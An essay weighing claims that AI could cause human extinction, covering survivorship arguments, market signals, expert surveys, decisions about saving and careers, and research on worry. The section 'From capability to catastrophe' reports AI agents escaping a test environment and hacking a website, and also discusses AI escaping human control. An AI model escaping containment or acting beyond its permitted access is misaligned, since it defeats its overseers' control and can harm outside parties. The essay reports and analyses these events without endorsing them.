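*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, disputes this conclusion. Thomas accepts that we could never find our own extinction in the records, but denies that this biases our estimates in the way that studying only successful companies would bias a book on business. The difference is that our survival is itself evidence. Suppose the chance of extinction was either 50% a century or 1% a century, and both seemed equally likely at the start. Humanity would have a 0.1% chance of surviving ten centuries at the higher risk (0.5¹⁰) and a 90% chance at the lower (0.99¹⁰). Anyone alive after ten centuries should therefore favour the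 lower risk by about 900 to 1. The philosopher John Leslie had a similar example, in which fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss.

Thomas has the stronger argument. A long, clean record is evidence of safety, and the trainers are entitled to use it.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) calculated from humanity's roughly 200,000 years of survival that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. Asteroids and volcanoes were a danger throughout that time, so our survival is strong evidence about the risk they pose. It is little evidence about the risk from superintelligent AI, which did not exist in any of those years. This is a better reply to the trainers than the one about missing observers, and it doesn't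 depend on settling a dispute in probability theory.

The missing-observer reply also doesn't apply to the breakdown of a society, which people can survive. Wulfstan was wrong that the world was about to end, but two years after his sermon the Danish prince Cnut conquered England.

If past false alarms count against people who predict doom, failed predictions based on instinct should count against people who rule it out on instinct. A writer in The Argument reviewed predictions about AI for 2025 and was struck by how badly those based on "vibes" had done. Some of these forecasters expected AI to have little economic impact because they hated it. Others liked technology and expected AI to make everyone smoothly richer.

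### Who benefits from the warnings

Ball thinks journalists should ask where the warnings come from before asking whether the numbers are right. AI companies have several things to gain from the warnings. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, argues that frightened governments might pass rules that rich AI companies could easily meet but new competitors could not. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that the September warnings arrived when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

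This argument can hold even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. Ball thinks Silicon Valley has long cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that these men now seem to believe it. In his view, they think AI must be terribly dangerous because their own genius produced it.

If he is right, their testimony loses its value as evidence. A warning is evidence of danger only if people would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. A smoke alarm that goes off every evening, whether or not there is a fire, gives a family no reason to leave the house. Likewise, if the culture of AI companies would produce warnings of extinction 80% of the time whether or not AI was dangerous, hearing one should not change a listener's estimate of the danger.

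Distrusting the companies' warnings should leave a person's estimate of the risk where it was before the warnings, not reduce it to zero. A family with a faulty smoke alarm still doesn't know whether the house is on fire. To conclude that AI is safe, a sceptic needs evidence of safety, and the companies' motives are not evidence of that.

Some of the people who warn also have little to gain from the companies' success. Ball himself mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely and told the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9, 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". He also mentions Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which appeared long before companies were selling AI chatbots. Benthall accepts that the worry is old and that it partly motivated many founders of AI companies, which means those founders were worried before they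 had businesses to promote.

This doesn't make the witnesses fully independent. Coxon resigned, but he had spent three years among colleagues who already believed in the danger. Campaigners need donors, and Robbins traces much of the British campaign to wealthy American backers. Jensen Huang, who says there is nothing to fear, also has an interest, because he sells AI chips. Anyone who discounts people with a stake in the answer will have few left to listen to and will have to look at the arguments instead.

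### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined those arguments in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme on which many AI researchers have appeared. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises and sort them by type. For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. They then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

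| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Current facts were the most common kind of premise, but they made up a much smaller share of the disagreements between the two sides than of the premises. About two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts.

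Two of the guests illustrate this. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects AI to improve gradually and new techniques to spread quickly, so that no single system gains a decisive lead. He also expects people's own AI assistants to block AIs that try to manipulate them, much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, with no second chance after a failure. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

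People's motives don't answer either question. Even if LeCun proved that every warning was a sales pitch, he could still be wrong about whether failures are recoverable.

The method has limits. Language models did the sorting, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. The reasons people give on a podcast may also differ from the ones that persuaded them. And Ball could object that guests who mostly share the industry's framing of the subject are unlikely to dispute it. However, Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months working through their differences. It also found that those differences came more from beliefs about causes and forecasts than from values.

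### Whether believers act as if they believe

People who warn of a catastrophe but don't act as if they expect one invite doubt about whether they mean it. Robbins applies this test to the lords and MPs. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, argued in *Time* that governments should agree to stop the largest AI projects and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. Robbins writes that if the British signatories really expect extinction, they should accept that logic too, but they ask only for a bill. Taylor (2026), in *If AI Could End Humanity, Why Aren’t We Acting Like It?*, puts a similar challenge to everyone involved, asking why they treat something so dangerous as a race.

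But believing in a danger doesn't commit a person to the most drastic response, because they must also think it would work and not make things worse. Robbins himself supplies an example. In 1002 Æthelred feared that Danes living in England would assassinate him, so he ordered their deaths, and in Oxford his supporters burned a church with people inside. He was evidently sincere, but Danish armies kept coming and eventually took his kingdom. Someone just as sincere about AI might reasonably support legislation rather than air strikes.

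A believer's private life should not look very different either. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should still plan for the 90% chance that she will have a mortgage to pay after that. Even if the risk continued at 1% a year, humanity would have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years (0.99³⁰), so she would be unwise to cash in her pension. The friend in The Point's essay, who considered not saving for retirement, was if anything overreacting to his own estimate.

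Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that would give the world cheap energy but had a 10% chance of killing everyone at some point in the next 50 years. He expects that most people would want to hold off. He thinks they stay calm about similar claims for AI because people respond to how a risk feels. If so, calm behaviour is weak evidence of disbelief. AI companies, for their part, can fear superintelligence and still work on it because they expect their rivals to build it anyway, which should worry the public more than hypocrisy would.

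### What bond markets can tell us

Investors might seem to offer a cleaner test, because they lose money when they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed looking at real interest rates (rates after inflation). If people expect humanity to die out soon, they have less reason to save, because nobody will be left to spend the savings. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Rates should also rise if people expect AI to make them enormously rich, since they will have less need to save.

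The standard formula is:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future. ρ includes the chance of not being alive. If humanity's chance of surviving each year is s, extinction risk adds −ln(s) to the rate. A risk of 1% a year adds −ln(0.99) = 0.01005, or about one percentage point. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years adds 1.05 points. Explosive growth would have a far larger effect. With σ at 1 and the rest of ρ at 1%, growth of 30% a year would push the real rate to 31%.

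In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported that the American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, after being below zero in March. They concluded that either advanced AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) drew the first conclusion, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with human-level AI arriving within 20 years, although a one-year rate mostly reflects what people expect in the next year.

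Real rates have risen a great deal since. At an auction in November 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a real yield of 1.843%, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield had reached 2.91% by December 2, 2026. The increase of 1.07 percentage points is close to what the formula would predict if investors had come to accept Hubinger's estimate over the year.

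The rise in yields is not good evidence that investors expect an AI catastrophe. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes most of the year's rise to an inflation shock. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, connects it with heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies, but the companies' borrowing is a sign that they are building data centres, not that investors expect to die. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits. He notes that long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, which is hard to explain if AI had been driving yields up. Anyone who argued in 2023 that low rates showed the danger was remote would now have to explain why high rates don't show that it is close.

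A more careful test looks at how interest rates move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. If progress in AI made investors expect either extinction or great wealth, yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, this implies that the average release cut the yearly probability investors assigned to an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 percentage points. The paper also discusses other explanations, such as AI making rich households richer and so increasing demand for safe assets.

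Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download. Yields rose around the release of open models and fell around the release of closed ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. He also added up the effects that an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study implied for releases in 2023 and 2024, and got a fall of three percentage points in the yearly chance of "bliss or doom". To fall that far, the chance must have started at three percent or more, and interest rates in 2022 were too low for investors to have believed that.

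Investors also might not correct the market if it were wrong. An investor who expects extinction and bets on rising rates can profit only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money. Evidence that the threat of death changes saving comes mainly from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found essentially no evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. The threat of lesser disasters may even lower rates, because frightened people who expect to survive save more. At present, the market test supports neither side.

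### Very small probabilities

Some people think the numbers don't matter, because a sensible person ignores far-fetched possibilities, however terrible. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named and Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward. Suppose the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life, and Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that he can deliver. The expected reward is 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can promise more.

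If maximizing expected value means Pascal should hand over his money, something has gone wrong. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. A person has only one life, so she can't count on a long series of such bets to average out, and someone who accepts them all may well end up poor, having gained nothing.

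The idea is much older than the mugger thought experiment. In 1777 the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000. He calculated from mortality tables that a healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within 24 hours, and observed that such men don't spend the day in fear. Monton's threshold is far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

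Some arguments about AI resemble the mugging. Benthall describes risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. If the exposure includes every human life until the sun burns out, almost any probability of extinction produces an enormous risk. Someone who distrusts that calculation has a good point, and Monton's rule would keep her from being persuaded by the size of the stakes alone.

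But the rule doesn't justify ignoring the risk if Hubinger's estimate is right. A 10% chance is 1,000 times Buffon's threshold, which is itself unusually high.

As with floods and seat belts, whether a risk seems negligible depends on the period considered. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is less than 1 in 30,000 a day, which Buffon would have ignored. But the 56-year-old man in his example has about a 3.6% chance of dying within the year, and a sensible man facing that risk writes a will, even if he ignores it from day to day.

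### How good the estimates are

The dispute is about whether anyone should believe a figure like 10%. The best-known survey is the 2023 one that Kestin and Soares compared with their Harvard audience. It asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. The median and mean would be the same if eight out of ten researchers had said 5% and the other two had said 61%.

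Forecasters who don't build AI tend to be less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of forecasting politics and economics, put it at 0.38%. The institute's later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics among them put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%.

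| Who gave the estimate | What it covers | Probability | Multiple of Buffon's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans within ten years | Over 10% | Over 1,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 16.2% | 1,620 |
| AI researchers, 2023, median | The same | 5% | 500 |
| AI experts, 2022, median | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 300 |
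| Superforecasters, 2022, median | The same | 0.38% | 38 |
| Sceptics, 2024 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 12 |

The estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so they shouldn't be averaged. But even the sceptics' estimate is twelve times the probability below which Buffon thought a risk could be ignored.

All of these numbers could be badly wrong. Nobody can check them against past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting how governments and armies will respond to it. The surveys leave out researchers who didn't reply. The figures that made headlines in 2026 came from individuals who chose to speak, and worried people have more reason to speak. The superforecasters' record gives little reason to trust their estimates either, because it comes from questions that resolve within a few years. Kestin and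 Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

Doubt about the estimates does not by itself make the risk negligible, however. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 5% chance that Hubinger's reasoning is sound, and that otherwise the danger is zero. Her estimate should be 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10), which is still 50 times Buffon's threshold. To get below the threshold, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure that he is wrong.

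A mugger could try the same trick by asking Pascal for just a little credence. The difference is that Pascal has no reason to believe the mugger at all, and the mugger raises his offer because he has no evidence. The case for taking Hubinger's figure seriously has to rest on evidence about AI, and how bad extinction would be adds nothing to it.

### From capability to catastrophe

The simplest reason to put the chance of catastrophe near zero is that AI isn't good enough to be dangerous. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow (posting as mostlysignssomeportents, 2026) says he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. One of the most common arguments among optimists on the Lex Fridman podcast was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

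The record of AI systems counts against the idea that they are too weak to do harm. Kestin and Soares point to the systems' new contributions to theoretical physics, and Forlini reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's website. A system can do harm without being conscious, whether or not one calls it intelligent.

Evidence that AI is capable is not yet evidence that it will cause a catastrophe. In Benthall's terms, we learn something from the hack about the hazard, but little about how vulnerable humanity is to it. Crippling a country's power supply would take far more than breaking into one company's website, and killing everyone would take more still.

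How much the hack should change someone's mind depends on which catastrophe she fears. One fear is that criminals or a hostile government will use AI to attack hospitals and power stations. Such attackers already have the motive, and an AI that can hack would supply skills that many of them lack. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control also needs evidence that a model would pursue aims of its own and could keep people from stopping it. The agents' escape makes that idea less hypothetical, but people found out and no catastrophe followed, which is roughly what LeCun would expect. Yampolskiy would answer that people could recover from this failure, but might not be able to recover from one involving a more capable system.

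## The argument that worry is useless to an individual

A reader who has gone through the estimates and settled on a 10% chance of catastrophe may still doubt that the number matters to her life. She can't change it, and she would go to work tomorrow whether it was 1% or 30%. Being unable to do anything about the risk can be a reason to stop worrying about it.

The clearest case for that conclusion is *You will be OK* (2026), which Boaz Barak posted on LessWrong on New Year's Day. Barak is a computer science professor at Harvard and works on alignment at OpenAI. He was responding to *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (2025), by a young AI safety researcher named Parv, because that post and its comments had made him concerned for young people. In one comment, a 15-year-old wondered whether to study for exams that might not matter in five years.

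Barak argues that a person who can't control some probability X of doom should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X instead of worrying about X. Americans and Russians did this during the Cold War, when they might have died in a nuclear war but "still went about their lives". Where people have some control, as with road accidents, he recommends taking sensible precautions, such as wearing a seat belt, and then putting the danger out of mind.

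He says companies and societies should worry about X unless it is practically zero, while individuals should spend most of their time not worrying about it unless it is practically one. He denies encouraging complacency, and tells readers to hold governments and companies, including his own, accountable for preparing for the worst.

So many readers complained about the title, "You will be OK", that Barak added an explanation. He meant it partly as a prediction that AI will most likely make most people's lives much better, and partly as a working hypothesis, a way to live from day to day whatever the odds. The working hypothesis is supposed to hold even for a reader who distrusts Barak's judgement and so has no reason to accept his prediction. Simple algebra can test whether it does.

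### When the probability drops out

Write U(a, no catastrophe) for how well a person's life goes if she follows plan a and no catastrophe comes, and U(a, catastrophe) for how well it goes if one does. The expected value of the plan is:

V(a) = (1 − X)·U(a, no catastrophe) + X·U(a, catastrophe)

Now suppose that nothing she does affects X, and that the catastrophe would be equally bad for her whatever she had done beforehand. The last part of the formula is then the same for every plan, so it cancels when she compares plan a with plan b:

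V(a) − V(b) = (1 − X)·[U(a, no catastrophe) − U(b, no catastrophe)]

As long as X is below 1, the plan that is better without a catastrophe is better overall. If learning the violin would be worth 10 to her and learning Spanish 8, the violin is better by 1.8 when X is 10% and by 0.2 when X is 90%. Her estimate of X affects only how much the choice matters.

Worry fits into the same formula. If worrying makes her lose some sleep and enjoyment, it lowers the value of her life whether or not the catastrophe comes. Worrying could make up for this only by leading her to find or carry out a better plan than she otherwise would.

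So Barak is right if his assumptions hold. They can fail in three ways.

An individual may be able to change the probability of catastrophe. If one plan makes catastrophe less likely than another, its expected benefit is the reduction in probability multiplied by the difference in value between a world without a catastrophe and a world with one. Parv feared that "my impact on risk almost certainly will round down to zero". A reader replied that a whole percentage point was too much to expect, and that a reduction of between 0.01 and 0.0001 percentage points was a more reasonable aim. In a world of 8 billion people, reducing the risk of everyone dying by even 0.0001 percentage points would save 8,000 lives in expectation. It would do little more for the individual's own safety than avoiding three or four car trips, if one trip in 3.5 million ends in a fatal accident. She can therefore treat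 her influence as zero if she cares only about herself, but not if she also cares about strangers. This assumes that she has that much influence, and whether political action gives ordinary people any is a separate question.

Her plan may also make a difference even if catastrophe comes. This objection applies to Barak's own example of nuclear war. One of his critics argued that such a war was never likely to kill everyone, and that quite simple preparations would have greatly improved a person's chances. The critic thought the United States could cheaply extend its food stocks from 6–12 months to two or three years. Other readers doubted this, and asked about nuclear winter and where farmers would get fertiliser. Barak replied that he was describing how the typical city dweller felt, not recommending a policy. Even so, an attitude that makes sense for extinction makes much less sense for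 a breakdown of society that some people would survive. And even if extinction is coming, people may have years beforehand to spend money or see their children.

Finally, the formula has only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. But humanity might survive and she might still lose her job to a machine, in which case preparation could help her a great deal. Most of the young people who argued with Barak worried about losing their jobs at least as much as about dying.

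### Saving for retirement

A 10% risk of catastrophe is no reason to cash in a pension, but it might be a reason to save a little less.

Take a woman who earns $40,000 a year and would save 10% of it, or $4,000, if there were no danger. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone just as she retires. Assume that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her well-being, so that an extra $100 means more to her when she is poor. She then wants the share of income s that makes this as large as possible:

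ln(1 − s) + k·(1 − X)·ln(s)

The first term is the benefit of spending during her working life, which she enjoys whatever happens later. The second is the benefit of spending in retirement, which she enjoys only if there is no catastrophe. The number k sets how much retirement counts, and k = 1/9 makes 10% the best share to save when X is zero. The best share in general is:

s = k(1 − X) / (1 + k(1 − X))

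If X is 10%, the numerator is 0.1 and the denominator is 1.1, so she should save 9.1% of her income, or $3,636 a year. She can spend the other $364.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (2025) proposes an easier rule to remember. A saver estimates the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the world, will not have arrived by her retirement, and saves that percentage of the normal amount. According to the post, the rule probably recommends saving slightly too little, and the formula supports this. The table assumes that catastrophe is the only way AI could transform the world.

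| Chance of catastrophe by retirement | Yearly saving by the simple rule | Yearly saving by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 10% | $3,600 | $3,636 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $2,105 |
| 95% | $200 | $221 |

Barak's advice is not strictly correct here, because the money she spends before the catastrophe does her some good even if the catastrophe comes. But if she ignored a 10% risk and went on saving $4,000, she would lose the equivalent of only about $19 a year in spending. Ignoring a 95% risk would cost her about $3,200 a year.

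*You can't really bet on doom* (2025) drew a reply that takes Barak's reasoning to its limit. According to the reply, even someone who faces a 95% chance that the universe will disappear overnight should plan for the other 5%, in which they will want their retirement savings. This is correct if the end comes overnight, because nobody would have time to spend the money, but it would be poor advice for someone with 30 years to enjoy it.

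The same point explains an odd exchange under Barak's post. A reader who had worked with hospice patients said the calmest were usually those who had most fully accepted that they would die. Barak answered that he didn't think doom was probable enough to justify the comparison. The size of X does matter, because patients have some time left and can use it well or badly. If X simply cancelled, its size would make no difference, and a dying patient should plan only for recovery.

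Some people think AI makes long-term saving pointless even if all goes well. *Rational retirement plans* argues that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years and will either kill the saver or make everything so cheap that her savings hardly matter. On that view, if she gives catastrophe a 10% chance and universal plenty 40%, she should add the two, and the simple rule has her save half the normal amount, or $2,000. The argument is weak where it assumes she would share in the plenty. Governments might not give people an income when machines take their jobs, and a person whose job AI may soon automate has a reason to save more than usual.

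Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, firmly advised saving, although he thought it very likely that AI would kill everyone if people built a sufficiently capable system soon. His reasoning still holds. Savings are useful in many strange futures as well as in an ordinary old age, and an American who changes her mind can empty a retirement account in about a week, for a 10% penalty and the tax. He also mentions the nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who did not pay into their pensions because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Mowshowitz thinks this may not have been so crazy given what they knew, but the nuclear war did not happen and they lived to old age.

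Borrowing is riskier than saving too little. Chow and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that anyone who thought investors were wrong about AI could borrow cheaply and spend the money. Mowshowitz advised against any large debt except a mortgage, because even someone who expects doom within decades has a good chance of having to repay the loan before then. Inflation-adjusted interest rates have also risen a lot since 2023, so borrowing would now cost more.

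### Choosing a career

A hypothetical 20-year-old is choosing between software and electrical work. As a software developer she would earn $90,000 a year, or $30,000 in whatever job she could find if AI took over software work. As an electrician she would earn $65,000 either way. These figures are invented. She again puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, and q is the chance that AI automates software work if there is no catastrophe.

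Software: 0.9 × [(1 − q) × $90,000 + q × $30,000]

Electrical work: 0.9 × $65,000

The 0.9 appears in both lines, so the risk of catastrophe cancels out, as Barak says, and she would make the same choice if X were 50%. The risk of automation does affect her choice. If q is 20%, software pays an average of $78,000 if the world survives, and she should choose it. If q is 50%, it pays $60,000, and she should become an electrician. The two careers are equal when q is about 42%. If each extra dollar means less to her the more she has, as in the retirement example, she should switch at about 30%, because the fall to $30,000 would hurt more than the higher salary would help.

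X matters again when she is considering a long training program. The sacrifice comes now and the benefit later, so a 10% chance of catastrophe reduces the expected benefit by about a tenth. That should change her mind only if the decision was already close. The 15-year-old should almost certainly study for the exams, which take a few months and keep most careers open.

But nobody knows q. In 2023 Mowshowitz suggested learning to code, because if AI ever wiped out the demand for programmers, they would have bigger worries. By January 2026 one of Barak's critics was telling students, "I wouldn't do entry level software". Barak thought the evidence was mixed and that workers with 10 to 15 years of experience might suffer more than new graduates, since they are less adaptable but not yet financially secure. A student who had followed any one of them might have ended up in the wrong career. She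 would do better to look for skills useful in several jobs and to avoid commitments that are hard to undo.

### What Barak's readers objected to

Several readers thought Barak was telling them to ignore anything with a probability below one half. One wrote that people wear seat belts although they are quite unlikely to die in a car crash, and give up smoking although most smokers may well not die of lung cancer. This reader put the bar for "not worth thinking about" well below 1%. Barak replied that he had said much the same thing about seat belts himself, and the reader admitted missing it. The objection refutes one possible reading of his prediction, since a good outcome can be the most likely one without the others being negligible. It doesn't refute the algebra, because someone who wears a seat belt can change what happens to her.

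One commenter joked about a ship's captain who hears that there is an 80% chance of hitting an iceberg and decides to concentrate on the other 20%. The captain is foolish because he can steer. Barak's advice is for people who, like the passengers, can't steer, and he explicitly asks for more from the people in charge.

The most persistent critic worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and set extinction aside to talk about money and work. This critic argued that in an ordinary bad economy, young people can see roughly what is coming and adapt to it. With AI, they can't confidently rule out either slight or almost total automation, few of them have the means to prepare for both, and equally eminent experts contradict each other. For this critic, "the uncertainty is not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem." Barak wants people to concentrate on the 1 − X in the formula, but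 that covers a range of outcomes, and a good plan for one may be terrible for another.

Barak answered that AI would probably turn out well for nearly everyone or badly for nearly everyone, so he did not expect a lucky few to escape while the rest fell into a permanent underclass. He added that rapid economic growth could pay for far more generous public services. These are forecasts, and another reader pointed out that wages may have taken as long as a century to recover after earlier waves of automation. Even if everyone in a profession lost their jobs in the same year, those with savings would get through it more easily. Barak eventually agreed that he had addressed only part of people's fears, and "maybe not the most important part".

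Other readers objected to Barak's position. A young person who felt adrift wrote that it was easy for a Harvard professor with a well-paid job at a leading AI company to feel things would be fine, and compared him to someone on a hill reassuring a village as a tsunami approaches. Barak accepted that he was comfortable, but said that his hill was only a two-inch mound of sand when it came to extinction, so it would give him almost no protection.

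He is right about that, because no salary would protect him or his two children from an event that kills everyone. The reader is right about unemployment, though, because savings do protect people from it. He could also be too optimistic about X if cheerful people are more likely to join AI companies and stay there. That would be a good reason to discount his prediction, but anyone can check the algebra without trusting him.

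One reader described the post as a "call to quietism" and said it conflicted with civic duty, because everyone in a democracy has some control over what happens. Barak asked how it was a call to quietism. He has a point, because he had told readers that they could and should campaign for whatever they believed in, including a pause in AI development, though a tired reader might still take away only the title.

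His division of labour also depends on institutions doing their share, and he doesn't think they are. In March 2026 he wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that society was not ready for AI and showed no signs of getting ready. He thought this was perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he considered a pause impractical and doubted that governments would use the time well. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November the leaders of his own company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards before each step up. Such limits are still far from being in place.

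Worrying doesn't become more useful to an individual when governments are unprepared, but she does have more reason to find out whether she could do anything, because she can't assume that someone else is handling the problem.

### What worry costs and when it helps

People often treat worrying about a danger, knowing about it and guarding against it as the same thing. A driver who knows that crashes happen can put on her seat belt and then think about something else. Worrying for the rest of the journey would not make her safer. It is less clear whether people would take precautions at all if they didn't worry first.

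Little research covers worry about an AI catastrophe. The closest substitute is research on climate worry, since climate change is also an enormous danger that one person can barely affect. Lenhard, Fernández de la Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Climate worry*, surveyed 1,221 Swedish adults about their worry, their daily functioning and what they did for the environment, such as recycling, taking trains or joining demonstrations. People who worried more often and more intensely did more. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the link with action was 0.45 for how often people worried and 0.34 for how intensely. Some people's worry interfered with their work, home or social life, but this impairment had almost no additional link with action (0.05).

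About 40% of the sample said they were very worried about the climate and worried about it every day. Roughly a third of these people, 153 of 484, were significantly impaired. Of those 153, 85% screened positive for depressed mood and 30% for sleep problems, compared with 29% and 10% of everyone else surveyed. A quarter had asked a health service for help with their worry.

In the survey by Lenhard and colleagues, people whose lives worry had disrupted were not doing noticeably more for the climate than equally worried people who were coping. Two thirds of the most worried group were coping, which suggests that someone can take a danger very seriously and still cope. The survey can't show what caused what, because depression may make people worry about the climate, and joining a campaign may make them think about it every day. The researchers also found their participants through advertisements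 with the question "Are you worried about the climate?", so the percentages don't describe Swedes in general.

Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, distinguished worry about the environment from hopelessness in surveys of 339 and 313 adults in Germany. People who worried more also did more for the environment, and were no less happy or satisfied with their lives. Those who felt hopeless were less happy and did no more than anyone else. If the same is true of AI, hopelessness is the greater concern, and telling hopeless people to worry less may not help them.

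Other recent studies broadly agree that distress is not what makes people act. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, a British study, found that concern was enough to make people more likely to act, although anxiety accounted for part of the effect. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* found that, among American students, the distressing parts of climate anxiety had only a limited link with behaviour. The motivational part had a stronger link, but this means little more than that people who are keen to act do so. *Hope and Fear*, a survey of teenagers in northern California, found more activism among those with stronger feelings about the climate, whether positive or negative.

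These results may not carry over to AI. As the essay in The Point notes, people know what they can do about climate change but not about AI, so the same amount of worry may produce less action and more hopelessness.

Research on anxiety about AI is newer and mostly about fears other than catastrophe. In the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) divides this anxiety into five kinds, one of which is existential or catastrophic anxiety about the future. The others concern keeping up with the technology, losing one's job, losing control to opaque systems, and the blurring of the line between people and machines. Jo does not regard AI anxiety as a diagnosis and sees limited evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms. Jo cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which people under more stress from AI were more anxious, but the stress accounted for only about 12% of the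 differences in anxiety.

Large surveys have not yet shown whether people who are anxious about AI fear extinction. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports that 3,270 adults surveyed in January 2025 scored an average of 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147. Women, older people, retired people and those with little education scored highest. Retired people have no jobs to lose, so they must be anxious about something else. The scale can't show whether that is extinction, because it only measures anxiety about learning to use AI, jobs, AI's effects on society and humanlike machines.

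The best evidence about worry over catastrophe itself is still what individuals have written. In *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* (2023), a content writer says she first worried that a chatbot might take her job, then ended up spending every free moment looking for experts' estimates of when AI would kill everyone. The answers ranged from three years to never. "It's like having received diagnoses from about 30 different doctors," she wrote. She felt paralysed, and found it extremely hard to make herself save money or look for a job she liked.

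Her worry had stopped her from taking precautions that would have helped in most futures. A 10% chance of catastrophe might justify putting $364 less a year into a pension, but it can't justify losing the will to save at all. Jo makes a similar point about people who fear they can't keep up with AI. Their anxiety can prompt them to learn new skills, but excessive anxiety leads to avoidance, withdrawal and self-blame.

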